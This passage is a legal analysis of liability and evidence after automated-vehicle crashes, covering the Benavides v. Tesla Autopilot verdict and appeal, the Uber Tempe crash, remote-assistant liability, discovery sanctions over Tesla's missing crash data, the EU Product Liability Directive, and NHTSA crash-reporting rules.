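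The link between Tesla's marketing and McGee was weak. No evidence showed that he had seen the commercial or heard Musk's predictions, and he did not think Musk had affected his decision to buy. He had probably watched videos online, including one of drivers with their hands off the wheel. Bloom also criticised the plaintiffs' lawyers for quoting Musk out of context, according to *Tesla's "Nuclear" Verdict* (2025), a commentary by the law firm Hanson Bridgett. But Florida jurors can judge a design by what an ordinary consumer would expect, and a company's advertising helps shape that expectation even if a particular driver never saw it.

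### From $129 million to $243 million

On 1 August 2025 the jury gave McGee 67% of the blame and Tesla 33%. It valued the losses of Benavides Leon's parents at $59 million and Angulo's at $70 million, a total of $129 million. Florida law generally requires each party to pay only its own share, so Tesla owed $42.57 million, with $19.47 million going to the parents and $23.1 million to Angulo. McGee's share was $86.43 million. He had settled separately with the victims for an undisclosed sum, and they can't collect the rest of his share from Tesla.

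The jury then added $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla alone, bringing the company's total to $242.57 million. The $329 million in early reports included McGee's share. Punitive damages required clear and convincing evidence of intentional misconduct or of gross negligence, meaning conscious disregard for other people's safety. The jurors could also consider Tesla's wealth. The company was worth about $1 trillion at the time, so the $200 million was about 0.02% of its value.

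Comparative fault therefore saved Tesla $86 million but did not reduce the punitive award, which made up more than four-fifths of the total Tesla was ordered to pay. Tesla had refused the plaintiffs' offer to settle for $60 million before the verdict, according to Fortune (2025).

### The case for overturning the verdict

In its post-trial motion, Tesla (2025) asked Bloom to throw out the verdict, order a new trial or cut the award. She refused in February 2026, ruling that the evidence "more than supports" the verdict and that Tesla had raised no new arguments, according to Insurance Journal. Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Florida, Georgia and Alabama (No. 26-10858). In July the attorneys general of all three states asked the court to reverse the judgment or at least reduce the punitive damages, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase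 Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*.

Tesla mainly argues that McGee was the sole cause, because he was speeding, wasn't looking, and had overridden the cruise control with his foot. The override is weaker evidence than it sounds, because both sides agreed that he never pressed the accelerator more than 20% of the way and that some of Autopilot stayed on. They disputed whether the car could still have braked by itself. Tesla would have a stronger argument in a more recent Texas crash, in which a Model 3 hit a house and killed a 76-year-old woman. The NTSB found that the driver had pressed the accelerator all the way down and "overrode" Autopilot, according to Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says*.

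The plaintiffs have a harder problem with causation. A geofence would have disabled Autopilot on Card Sound Road, but McGee might still have reached for his phone. Other drivers run that stop sign without Autopilot, and Mary Cummings, one of the plaintiffs' experts, conceded that it would be speculative to say whether McGee would have used his phone without Autopilot. But McGee testified that he thought the car would stop for a parked vehicle, so he might have been more careful in an ordinary car. Courts usually leave such questions about human behaviour to juries.

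Tesla also argues that no car sold in 2019 had all the features the plaintiffs wanted. *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), which three other industry groups joined, points out that Florida law judges a design by the state of the art when the company made the product. It adds that automatic braking for objects outside the lane would have caused cars to brake for phantom threats and risk being hit from behind. This argument is good on braking but less convincing on the geofence and driver monitoring, because Cadillac's Super Cruise, on sale since 2017, worked only on mapped highways and used a camera to check that the driver was watching the road. A longer lockout after a strikeout would have needed no new hardware.

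Tesla and the Chamber both warn that the verdict will make companies drop safety features for fear of being sued over them. A company could avoid much of that legal risk by enforcing the limits in its own manual. The worry still has some basis, because a carmaker that sells a car without driver assistance faces no claim about how well the system monitors the driver.

The punitive damages look more vulnerable on appeal. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a free-enterprise legal group, argues that Florida allows them only for conduct comparable to manslaughter, and that a company which followed industry standards, worked to reduce misuse and bore a minority of the blame can't meet that standard. It relies on *Tesla v. Banner*, a 2025 decision in which a Florida appeals court refused to let the family of a driver who died using Autopilot seek punitive damages. Judge Kuntz (2025) wrote that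 the estate had not shown the necessary level of negligence. Federal courts applying Florida law normally follow such decisions, and Tesla says the evidence in the two cases is materially identical. But the Florida court ruled before any trial, on whether the estate could add the claim, while the *Benavides* jury heard the evidence in full. The driver's larger share of the blame also doesn't rule out punitive damages, because a company can act recklessly and still bear only a third of the blame for a particular crash.

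Tesla also disputes the size of the punitive award. Florida generally caps punitive damages at three times compensatory damages, and Tesla says that means three times its own $42.57 million share. The two sides had also agreed on a limit before the trial, and the plaintiffs say it was based on all the compensatory damages, including McGee's share, according to Michigan Public (2025). Three times $129 million is $387 million, so on their reading the award is within the limit. Tesla also argues that the US Constitution allows no more than a one-to-one ratio of punitive to compensatory damages here.

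| Possible result on appeal | Compensatory damages | Punitive damages | Tesla pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| The court upholds the whole judgment | $42.6 million | $200 million | $242.6 million |
| Three-to-one cap on Tesla's own share | $42.6 million | $127.7 million | $170.3 million |
| One-to-one limit | $42.6 million | $42.6 million | $85.1 million |
| No punitive damages | $42.6 million | None | $42.6 million |
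| McGee was the sole cause | None | None | Nothing |

Tesla has also asked for a new trial because the jury heard about Musk's statements, other Autopilot crashes and the company's handling of the crash data. The plaintiffs' lawyers say the jurors heard all the facts and divided responsibility accordingly. Electrek, which has been critical of Tesla, argues that a cap would weaken one of the few ways to make the company pay for overselling Autopilot.

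The Eleventh Circuit does not appear to have ruled yet, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) still listed the case as pending in August. Tesla has continued to settle similar claims, including another lawsuit over an Autopilot death in September (Carscoops, *Tesla Settles Potentially Costly Lawsuit Over Autopilot Death*, 2026). If the court decides that McGee was the sole cause, carmakers will have a nearly complete defence in driver-assistance cases where the driver was plainly careless, at least in federal cases under Florida law.

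### The Uber crash in Tempe

Tesla made both the car and the software in *Benavides*. Uber, by contrast, had fitted its own experimental driving system to a Volvo XC90 and was testing it on public roads in Tempe, Arizona. On the night of 18 March 2018, the car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a wide road away from any crossing. Rafaela Vasquez, an Uber employee, was behind the wheel as the safety driver, whose job was to take over if the system failed.

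The NTSB published its findings in November 2019. Uber's system had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, but it kept changing her classification, from a vehicle to an unknown object to a bicycle, and each change erased its record of her path. Uber had not programmed it to account for pedestrians outside crossings. When the system finally identified the danger, 1.2 seconds before the impact, it delayed braking for a second because Uber wanted to avoid false alarms. Volvo's emergency braking might have helped, but Uber had disabled it whenever Uber's system was driving. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the crash, and its system avoided the collision in 17.

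Even so, the NTSB named Vasquez's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. Her phone had been streaming a television show, though she has said she was only listening to it, and she spent about a third of the trip looking down. The NTSB listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of its safety drivers as contributing factors, along with Arizona's lack of oversight and Herzberg's decision to cross there. A few months before the crash, Uber had cut the crew in its test cars from two people to one.

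Uber settled with Herzberg's relatives within two weeks, but the criminal case took years. The local prosecutor's office had worked with Uber on a safety campaign, so it passed the file to Yavapai County to avoid a conflict of interest. In March 2019 the Yavapai County Attorney, Sheila Polk, wrote that there was no basis for holding Uber criminally liable as a corporation. She gave little explanation, but recommended that an expert examine what the person in the driver's seat should have seen. The NTSB published its full account of Uber's conduct eight months later, and prosecutors did not reverse her decision. In 2020 a grand jury charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty to the lesser crime of endangerment in July 2023 and received three years of supervised probation.

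Volvo faced no charges either, and the NTSB did not blame its car. As a separate supplier, Volvo also provided useful evidence. Its simulations showed that a standard safety feature, which Uber had switched off, would probably have prevented the crash, so Uber could hardly claim that the crash was unavoidable. In *Benavides*, no separate carmaker could have run the same comparison.

### The moral crumple zone

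The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for the way blame can settle on someone like Vasquez. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a collision to protect the people inside. *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) argues that a human with limited control over an automated system can similarly absorb the blame for its failure, which protects the technology and the company behind it. Elish's examples include the operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the pilots of Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 after its autopilot disconnected.

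One can test this idea on a crash by comparing how much control the person had with how much of the blame she received. Vasquez had no say over the delayed braking, the disabled Volvo system or the decision to send her out alone, and people are bad at watching a machine that nearly always works. But watching was her whole job, and a driver who had been looking ahead would probably have stopped or swerved, so she deserved some of the blame. The criminal case still fits Elish's description well, because prosecutors charged only her, although engineers and managers had also made serious mistakes. The civil side fits badly, since Uber paid the family.

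McGee had much more control than Vasquez. He chose the road and the speed, and he had ignored dozens of warnings. His 67% share of the blame does not look like scapegoating, and even Tesla's critics could accept a higher figure. Elish's account would have fit the result Tesla asked for, in which McGee took all the blame and Tesla's design choices were not faulted. The jury rejected that result, and the only judgment was against Tesla.

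A company can deliberately make the driver a crumple zone for blame, largely through warnings. Each warning a driver ignores becomes evidence against him, and Tesla and its supporters emphasized the ones McGee ignored. But the records of those warnings also showed that Tesla knew they weren't working on him. A company that logs misuse in such detail will find it harder to argue that the misuse was a surprise.

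### When the remaining humans work for the company

A company can owe much more when there is no driver to share the blame. If a driverless Tesla taxi had hit the Tahoe in the same way and the jury had put the losses at the same $129 million, McGee would not have been there to take 67% of the blame. Tesla would have owed the full amount, about three times as much, before any punitive damages. Hanson Bridgett makes the same point about driverless trucks.

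The humans still involved are mostly remote staff. A remote assistant usually answers questions from the car's software and doesn't steer. The software might send a question about whether a lane is closed, and the assistant looks at the camera feed and answers. Other staff may be able to drive a stuck car slowly to safety, and some only watch. Any of them can make a mistake. In Austin, for example, a remote assistant gave a Waymo car the wrong answer about a school bus.

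An employer is normally liable for harm that employees carelessly cause while doing their jobs (vicarious liability). So if a jury gave the software 40% of the blame and a remote assistant 60%, a firm responsible for both would owe all of the compensation. Blaming the assistant would not reduce what the firm owed. It might even help the victim, who could win by proving that the assistant misread a video, without having to prove that a trained model was defective. The firm would still be responsible if the assistant was bored, tired or watching a film at work, but probably not if he steered a car at someone out of personal spite.

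Punitive damages may give the firm another reason to blame its staff. In Florida, a company owes these damages for an employee's conduct only in limited circumstances, such as when its managers knowingly allowed that conduct or the company was itself grossly negligent. The firm therefore stands to pay less if the crash is blamed on one worker's mistake than on managers who ignored a known flaw. Vicarious liability also does not protect the worker from prosecution, as Vasquez's case shows. A remote assistant may have only a few seconds and a narrow camera view to answer a question that an engineer worded badly, which in Elish's terms is less control than Vasquez had.

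### Outsourcing the remote staff

A firm might try to escape vicarious liability by hiring another company to do the remote work, since a business is generally not liable for an independent contractor's negligence. Waymo told a Senate committee in February 2026 that some of its remote assistants work in the Philippines. An employer is vicariously liable for employees abroad too, but if a foreign contractor employed the assistants, a victim in Texas would have trouble collecting damages from that contractor.

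Outsourcing remote assistance might not shield a driverless-taxi firm from liability. The more a company controls how a contractor's workers do their jobs, the more likely courts are to treat them as its own staff. A driverless-taxi firm would typically have a lot of control, since it would train the assistants, write the questions they answer, design their screen and set their response times. The law also prevents companies from handing off some duties entirely, and in many states these likely include a taxi company's duty to keep passengers safe. A cyclist would have a weaker argument on this point than a passenger.

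The victim can also sue over the firm's own decisions. She can claim that it chose or supervised the contractor carelessly, or that a driving system is defectively designed if one wrong answer can make it move off. A Texas statute makes the owner of the driving system the operator under traffic law, regardless of who employs the remote staff.

If all these arguments failed, the cost to the victim could be large. Suppose a jury awarded $10 million and put 70% of the blame on a contractor's assistant and 30% on the taxi firm. If the assistant were the firm's employee, the firm would owe the full $10 million. In a state with several liability, a firm that is not responsible for the contractor's negligence would owe only $3 million. The victim would have to seek the other $7 million from the contractor, which may have few assets, the same problem victims face when a supplier is insolvent.

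The contractor might keep its own record of the question its remote assistant received and what the camera showed, which could give the victim a second source of evidence.

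## Getting evidence from the company that holds it

A contractor's record of a remote assistant's answer helps the injured cyclist only if she can get it. She will usually have her medical records, the police report and perhaps video from a shop's security camera. Company files contain almost everything else that would explain why the car hit her.

| Record | What it can show | Who has it with separate suppliers | Who has it at an integrated firm |
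|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor logs and video | What the cameras recorded, how the software classified it, when the car braked | The car's computer, with copies at the driving-system company and perhaps the operator | The firm, on its servers and in a car it may own |
| Model version and settings | Which software was running and what the last update changed | The model company, while the operator knows when each car got the update | The firm |
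| Training and test records | Whether engineers had seen the model mistake bicycles for signs | The model company, while the carmaker and installer have their own test results | The firm |
| Remote-assistance logs | The question, the camera view, the answer and the delay | The operator or its contractor | The firm, unless it outsources the work |
| Maintenance records | Whether the depot missed a dirty lens | The depot company | The firm |
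| Earlier incidents | Whether anyone knew of the danger | Each company knows of the complaints it received | The firm, for the whole fleet |

An integrated firm can match a video frame to a model version and a remote assistant's answer, which several suppliers with different file formats may struggle to do. But nobody else has a copy of these records to check against what the firm hands over. Regulators receive reports of some crashes, though these contain far less than the firm's logs.

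### Discovery and trade secrets in the United States

Once the cyclist sues, her lawyers can use discovery to demand documents, question engineers under oath and have an expert inspect the car. They can also subpoena companies she hasn't sued, so a depot or a parts maker may have to produce records even if nobody blames it. Federal courts limit requests to what is relevant and proportional to the case. If she only broke a wrist, an expert who can read driving logs may cost more than the claim is worth.

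Companies often object that their logs, test results and source code are trade secrets. American courts rarely let them withhold everything for that reason. The judge weighs the need for secrecy against the need for the evidence, and usually issues a protective order that lets only the lawyers, their experts and the court see the material. Experts may have to read source code on an offline computer in a supervised room. The cyclist gets her evidence this way, but it stays hidden from the public, and the next victim's lawyers may have to request it all over again unless the judge allows the first team to share it.

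If a company disobeys a discovery order, a judge can use Rule 37(b) of the federal court rules to treat a disputed fact as proven, bar a defence, or enter a default judgment, which means the company loses without a trial.

Rule 37(e) covers electronic records that a company should have kept but lost. According to the American Association for Justice, an association of plaintiffs' lawyers, the injured person has to show that the company failed to take reasonable steps to preserve them. She also has to show that other discovery can't replace them. Before 2015, some federal courts let jurors assume that evidence a company had lost through simple negligence was unfavourable to it. Since then, according to Allman (2020), harsh sanctions like this have required an "intent to deprive" the other side of the evidence. If the loss harmed her case but the company didn't intend to deprive her of the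 evidence, the judge can only order measures in proportion to the harm.

Judges sometimes find that intent. In 2020 a federal judge in California imposed case-ending sanctions on AllRide, a self-driving start-up accused of stealing trade secrets from its rival WeRide, according to Orrick's *Spoliation by Self-Driving Startup Leads to Terminating Sanctions* (2020). AllRide had left automatic email deletion running and moved staff to an app that erased their messages. Intent would be much harder to prove when a car's computer overwrites an old log on schedule.

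### The missing snapshot in Benavides

When a Tesla crashes, the car's Autopilot computer normally packs data about the crash into a file called a snapshot and sends it to the company. Tesla can use the snapshot to make an augmented video showing what Autopilot detected and how it responded. The *Benavides* plaintiffs began asking for the crash data and the video in May 2023. According to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Sealed Order on Motion for Rule 37 Sanctions* (2025), Tesla found footage from the forward camera and some diagnostic logs on its servers, but no snapshot. Tesla had searched by one identifier for the car's computer and another for the trip, and concluded that the car had never sent the file.

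The car had sent the data to Tesla right after the crash. According to *Tesla said it didn't have key data in a fatal crash*, a Washington Post report by Thadani and Siddiqui, Tesla's servers confirmed receipt and the car then marked its own copy for deletion, as Teslas routinely do. An Autopilot engineer testified that someone at Tesla had probably taken "affirmative action to delete" the company's copy as well.

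The police also had a chance to find the data. About two months after the crash, Corporal David Riso of the Florida Highway Patrol took two of the car's computers to a Tesla service centre, on a visit that one of Tesla's lawyers had arranged. A technician copied some files to a thumb drive and told him the data was corrupted. The technician later attested that he had never switched on the Autopilot computer, which held the snapshot. Tesla withdrew that account after finding evidence that the computer had transmitted data during the visit. One of the plaintiffs' experts said that switching it on could have started automatic updates that put the snapshot at risk.

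In August 2024 the plaintiffs' lawyers obtained both computers from the Highway Patrol. They took a forensic copy of the Autopilot computer to a hacker called greentheonly, who had spent years taking such computers apart. Within minutes he found data marked for deletion and confirmation that Tesla had received the snapshot. The plaintiffs then made their own augmented video. Tesla admitted it had the data all along, and its lawyer called the company's handling of it "clumsy".

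In the video, the system detects a vehicle from about 170 feet and a pedestrian from about 116 feet. At 62 miles per hour, the car covered those distances in about 1.9 and 1.3 seconds. It would have needed roughly 160 feet to stop under full braking, so braking at the first detection would barely have stopped it in time. The plaintiffs also told Judge Bloom that the log data would show the car's radar detecting the parked Tahoe from more than 350 feet, which would have left plenty of room to stop. The video could help either side. Tesla's lawyer, Joel Smith, argued that McGee would have had time to react if he had been watching the road, while the plaintiffs' lawyer, Brett Schreiber, stressed that the car never warned him the road was ending.

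### What the judge and the jury made of it

The plaintiffs asked Bloom for a default judgment, or at least a ruling that Autopilot was defective. She refused both in April 2025. She was not persuaded that Tesla had deliberately withheld or destroyed evidence, and she called its failure to find the data negligent. The plaintiffs had also received everything three months before the trial was due, so the delay had not damaged their case. She ordered Tesla to pay the plaintiffs' legal and expert costs for recovering and testing the snapshot and making the video.

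This was a modest penalty for a company that had wrongly told the court it had no more data, but Bloom had little legal room to impose a harsher one. Federal judges generally enter a default judgment only if the company acted wilfully or in bad faith, its conduct harmed the other side, and no milder sanction would work. If the Highway Patrol had thrown the computers away, the plaintiffs might have gone to trial without learning that the snapshot existed. If they had discovered the loss later, a finding of negligence would still have ruled out the harshest sanctions.

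The data dispute took up a good deal of the trial. The plaintiffs called three witnesses to testify only about it, according to Tesla's motion for a new trial. Bloom ruled that the company's handling of the data could not justify punitive damages because it had not caused the injury, but she let the plaintiffs argue in closing that it showed "consciousness of guilt" about the defects. After the verdict, the plaintiffs' expert Mary Cummings told the press that she thought the jury had awarded punitive damages because of a cover-up. Tesla's complaint has some force, because a search that went wrong in 2023 is weak evidence of whether Autopilot was defective in 2019. The plaintiffs would answer that a company confident in its product would have searched harder. The jurors gave no reasons for the $200 million, so nobody can tell how much the issue mattered to them.

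The plaintiffs were lucky that the police had kept the second copy. Automated-vehicle specialist Philip Koopman advises lawyers to make sure nobody touches the computer after a serious Tesla crash. He says in Insurance Journal's *Digging Into Tesla’s Liability in Crash Case* (2025) that a memory card behind the dashboard can hold data going back to the day of purchase, although the format is proprietary and the data is very hard to extract. After a less serious crash involving a robotaxi, the operator may take the car back to its depot, so that one firm controls both copies. Greentheonly told Thadani and Siddiqui that Tesla has been tightening access and that he couldn't extract the data from a similar crash today.

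### A finding of deliberate disregard

Another Florida judge treated Tesla more severely in October 2025, in a state-court case over a different fatal crash. In September and November 2023 the court had ordered Tesla to produce documents, and the plaintiffs wanted its internal test reports. In March 2025 Tesla sent more than 5,000 pages that contained none of those reports. It produced 123,000 pages of reports, photos and other test documents on 25 July, four days before a hearing on sanctions. CleanTechnica (2025) reported that the judge found Tesla had acted wilfully or in "deliberate disregard" of his orders.

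He also called Tesla's claim that it couldn't locate the reports "not credible", according to Electrek. Tesla's witness, Adam White, had testified that staff could find them by clicking on hyperlinks. *Tesla Sanctioned For Withholding Docs In Fatal Crash Case* (Bolado, 2025) reports that the format made the documents "virtually useless to the plaintiffs". In what appears to be the same case, the family of a 19-year-old woman has since asked for case-ending sanctions, alleging that Tesla kept refusing to hand over records of underbody impact tests (Law360, *Tesla Faces Case-Ending Sanctions In Fla. Fatal Crash Suit*). Employees' sworn testimony can partly make up for the lack of an outside supplier with its own copy of the records, but in this case the documents took almost two years to arrive.

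### Europe's Product Liability Directive

Courts in much of Europe have traditionally given injured people far less access to company records than American courts do through discovery. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) is meant to change that for claims over defective products. It replaces a 1985 law, and each member state must write it into national law.

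The Directive treats software as a product, except for free and open-source software supplied non-commercially. American courts still disagree about whether software is a product. Under the Directive, a digital service that a product needs to work, such as a cloud model that plans a robot's movements, counts as a component. The rules also cover manufacturers that build products and put them into service for their own use, so a firm that makes driverless taxis only for its own fleet can't avoid liability by arguing that it never put a product on the market.

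Manufacturers can normally defend themselves by showing that a defect probably did not exist when they sold the product. They lose this defence if the defect comes from software, an update, or the lack of an update needed for safety, and the software was still within their control. A manufacturer that can send updates has that control. Releasing a better version later doesn't by itself make the earlier one defective.

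Manufacturers also have a "development risk" defence for defects that nobody could have discovered with the scientific knowledge of the time. For a product they still control, the test includes knowledge gained after the sale too. If a robot is sold in 2027 and researchers learn in 2028 how to detect a flaw in its model, the maker could therefore be liable for an injury the flaw causes in 2029.

An injured person who presents enough facts and evidence to make her claim plausible can ask the court to order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence "at the defendant's disposal". The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court can protect trade secrets. The court can also require the company to present the evidence in an easily understood form, which would have helped the family with the 123,000 pages. According to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), messages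 between a company and its in-house lawyers aren't privileged in many member states, so they could also be used as evidence.

Under the EU's Product Liability Directive, the injured person still has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but in some situations the court presumes the defect or the link unless the company proves otherwise. A company that negligently fails to find its own crash data could face a presumption that the product was defective, because the Directive doesn't require intent or bad faith. American judges must find one or the other before imposing their harshest sanctions.

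A manufacturer is liable for any defective component that it integrated or allowed others to integrate, including a model it licensed. The component's maker is liable too, and the injured person can claim the whole amount from either. A small software company and the manufacturer can agree in advance that the manufacturer won't recover its losses from the software company. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the importer or the manufacturer's EU representative is liable as well. If there is neither, the company that handles warehousing and dispatch is liable.

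Under the Directive, a third party's carelessness doesn't reduce what the manufacturer owes. Under this rule, Tesla would have owed the *Benavides* victims McGee's share of the compensation as well as its own, and could then have tried to recover part of it from McGee. However, the Directive does not provide for punitive damages, and national law determines how much victims get for non-financial losses such as grief.

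These rules apply to manufacturers, component makers and others in the supply chain, but not to a company that only runs machines, such as a care home that uses another firm's robots. An integrated firm is both manufacturer and operator, so someone it injures can use the rules whenever a defect caused the injury. For people suing operators for carelessness, the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022. It would have let courts order disclosure about high-risk AI systems and, in some cases, presume that the carelessness caused the harmful output. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 after concluding that agreement was unlikely, so those claims still depend on each country's ordinary law.

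### A claim over a household robot

Suppose a woman in Hungary buys a household robot in January 2027. The firm that built the robot also trained its model and sends it updates. In March, while the robot is unloading the dishwasher, its arm swings out and breaks her cheekbone. An update two weeks earlier had made the arm faster. Her losses come to €60,000.

The claimant can prove the damage with hospital records. Her evidence of a defect is the date of the update and some online complaints from other owners, which probably make her claim plausible. She asks the court to order the firm to disclose the sensor log for the minute before the blow, both software versions, the safety tests on the update and any reports of similar accidents. The firm objects to handing over all its training data, and the judge may well agree that this goes further than necessary.

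| What she has to show | What the court then presumes | How the firm can answer |
|---|---|---|
| The firm failed to disclose relevant evidence | The robot was defective | Prove by other means that it was safe |
| The robot broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of injury | The robot was defective | Show that it complied, or that the rule concerned another danger, such as electric shock |
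| An obvious malfunction in ordinary use caused the injury | The robot was defective | Show that the arm moved normally and she reached into its path |
| The robot was defective, and such defects typically cause such injuries | The defect caused the injury | Show that a sound robot would also have hit her |
| Proof is excessively difficult, and a defect or a causal link is likely | The defect, the causal link or both | Show another cause, such as a botched repair by someone else |

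If the firm withholds the log, it will struggle to rebut the presumption, because the log is probably its best evidence. A firm that never recorded a log is in a better position, because the Directive requires companies to disclose evidence they have but does not itself require them to create any. The injured person would then have to argue that the arm obviously malfunctioned or that proof is excessively difficult.

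Suppose the firm discloses everything, but her expert still can't tell from the model's internal calculations why the arm swung out. She then asks for the presumption based on excessive difficulty. To show that a defect is likely, the expert tests an identical robot in a mock kitchen. The arm touches a dummy in none of 200 trials with the old software and in nine with the new software. The court could then presume both the defect and the causal link.

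The firm's best reply would be a log showing that the arm slowed correctly and the woman pulled on it. The firm couldn't argue that the robot was sound when she bought it, because it controlled the update. The development risk defence would also look weak, since a simple test had exposed the flaw. If she was partly at fault for pulling on the arm, the court could reduce her compensation, perhaps by a quarter to €45,000. If a neighbour had shoved the robot into her, the firm would still owe the full €60,000 as long as the defect also contributed to her injury.

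If the robot and its model came from separate companies, a claimant could choose to sue only the robot's maker, even if the fault lay in the model. But the disclosure rule covers only what a defendant has at its disposal, and the robot's maker might not have the model's test records, so the claimant would do better to sue the model company too. The model company could avoid liability by proving that the defect came from the robot's design or the robot maker's instructions.

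### Dates and national laws

Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put the Directive into national law. The new rules apply to products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December. They originally applied only after 9 December, and the old law covered only products from before that date, so neither would have covered a product first sold on the 9th. The EU corrected this in May 2026. A robot sold in November 2026 stays under the old rules, but it is less clear which rules apply if an update in 2027 changes it substantially.

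By August, only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished putting the Directive into national law, according to Reed Smith. Twelve countries had draft laws, including Germany, Slovakia and the Netherlands, which were on course to adopt theirs in the autumn. Another seven had taken early steps, and Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known public progress. An injured person generally can't rely on a directive directly against a private company, so until her country acts she has to use its existing law, though courts should interpret that law in line with the Directive where they can.

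The drafts also differ. Finland plans to exclude the development risk defence, so a maker there would be liable even for a flaw that nobody could have found. Germany keeps the defence for most products. Finland and Sweden have dropped "excessive" from the test of how difficult proof must be, according to Faegre Drinker's *Transposing the EU's New Product Liability Directive* (2026). That would make it easier for someone injured by a household robot to win the presumption there than in Hungary. The Directive doesn't expressly allow countries to vary this test, so courts may have to decide whether they can.

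### Industry's objections

The European Justice Forum, a business group in Brussels, complains that the Directive's standards are vague and wants the Commission to issue guidance on the presumptions. At a meeting in Brussels in March 2026, business leaders and lawyers also warned that differing national laws would fragment the single market and lead to more lawsuits. Faegre Drinker expects that claimants may choose to sue in whichever country is most favourable to them.

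Terms such as "excessive difficulties" are vague, but so is "reasonable care", which courts have applied for generations. Member states must publish final appeal judgments under the new rules, and the Commission will collect them in a public database. The meaning of these terms should therefore become clearer, but the first defendants will have to argue their cases without that guidance. The differences between countries are a better argument for making Finland and Sweden restore the missing word than for weakening the Directive.

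A product isn't presumed defective just because it is complicated, though companies worry that it will be. The injured person also has to show that a defect or a causal link is likely, and an integrated firm can then answer with its own logs and tests. A robot maker that licenses its model from another company has more reason to worry, because it may need that company's records to rebut a presumption. Reed Smith advises companies to check that their supplier contracts give them access to the information they would need to defend against a claim.

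## What the company must report after a crash

In the United States, companies with automated cars on public roads must report certain crashes to NHTSA within days, even if nobody sues. A court can usually order a company to hand over its records only after somebody sues. NHTSA first required these crash reports in 2021. The current rules, in NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), took effect on 16 June 2025 and run until April 2028. The agency plans to turn them into a permanent regulation.

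### Who reports, and which crashes

The order binds only the companies it names, currently 106. They include carmakers, developers of driving software, parts makers and firms that operate driverless cars. Jaguar Land Rover and Magna are on the list, so companies other than Waymo also have duties after a Waymo crash. Private owners have none, so if a Cybercab that Tesla has sold to a customer hits a cyclist, Tesla has to report it.

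A crash counts if the driving system was on at any point in the 30 seconds before it. A company can't leave out a crash just because the system switched itself off at the last moment, as Autopilot did 1.65 seconds before the collision on Card Sound Road. The company must also report a crash that the automated car causes without hitting anything, such as when it brakes for no reason and two cars behind it collide.

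| What happened | Driverless system | Driver assistance |
|---|---|---|
| Someone died or went to hospital, an airbag went off, or a vehicle hit a pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist | Within five days | Within five days |
| A truck had to tow a vehicle away, but none of the above | Within five days | No report |
| Property damage above $1,000 | By the 15th of the next month | No report |
| Smaller damage, if the car hit something or no other vehicle was involved | By the 15th of the next month | No report |

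The company's five days to report start when it hears of the crash from any source, including a news story or a lawsuit, even if it doubts the account. In September 2026, a Tesla taxi in Dallas drove over a pothole at about 29 miles per hour, and a passenger later claimed to have sought medical care. Tesla reported it, according to The Machine Record's *A Tesla autonomous vehicle (Tesla Model Y) was involved in a crash*.

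Before June 2025, companies had one day to report the most serious crashes. NHTSA's *Supporting Statements Part A* (2026) defends the later, longer deadline on the grounds that the one-day limit made companies keep staff on call at weekends, even though the agency often took several days to follow up.

The form covers the vehicle, its speed, the road, the injuries and the data available on the crash, and has a narrative section for what happened before, during and after the impact. The entry on available data could matter years later, because a company that lists video in its report will struggle to claim in court that it never had any. Late, incomplete or untruthful reports can cost a company up to $27,874 per violation per day, with a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations.

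Companies don't have to investigate a crash before or after they report it, though they must send an update if they learn something important. A carmaker whose cars send back little data may never learn that a driver was using its system. Tesla's cars report to the company automatically, so it learns of far more crashes. Companies also don't have to report how many miles their cars drive, so NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, the agency's guide to the data, warns against treating the number of reports as a measure of safety. Consumer Reports' *Transportation Department Keeps in Place Vital Car Crash Reporting Program* welcomed the 2025 decision to keep the order but complained that the new version did little about companies that under-report.

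### One report where there used to be two

Until June 2025, the maker and the operator of a driverless car could both be required to report the same crash. Now one report is enough, unless another company has materially different information. When NHTSA receives more than one report on a crash, it publishes a shared incident number, so anyone can compare the reports.

Suppose a driverless taxi hits a cyclist, and the company that developed its driving system and the company that built the car both file.

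| Entry (all invented) | Driving-system company | Carmaker |
|---|---|---|
| Where the information came from | Its own driving logs | An inspection of the damaged car |
| Speed before the crash | 24 mph | 31 mph |
| Narrative | The car braked promptly and the cyclist swerved into its path | The brakes engaged 0.6 seconds after the command |

Both companies could be telling the truth, since the driving system may have logged when it requested braking and the carmaker when the brakes responded. But an investigator who sees a gap of 7 miles per hour between their reports knows which records to request. If only the driving-system company had filed, the report would have described an unavoidable accident.

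Under the current order, the carmaker in this example still has to file because its information is different. This requirement is weak because it relies on the carmaker recognising the difference, which is hard if it hasn't seen the other company's report or if the narrative is confidential. A carmaker that hasn't inspected the car has no different information to report and can leave the reporting to its partner.

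NHTSA dropped the second report because duplicates had rarely helped its investigations and sometimes caused confusion. A second report probably adds little for most crashes, since two companies working from the same log will write much the same thing. It is valuable mainly when the first one is wrong, which should be rare. An integrated firm like Tesla never had a second company to contradict it, so the change affects separate suppliers more, by bringing them closer to Tesla's position.

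### What the public can read

NHTSA publishes the reports every month, without the exact date of the crash or the last six characters of the vehicle's identification number. Companies can ask it to withhold three other entries as confidential business information: the version of the driving system, whether the car was within the conditions the system was designed for, and the narrative. NHTSA asks companies to keep these requests narrow, but once a company files one properly, the entry stays hidden until the agency's chief counsel rules on the request.

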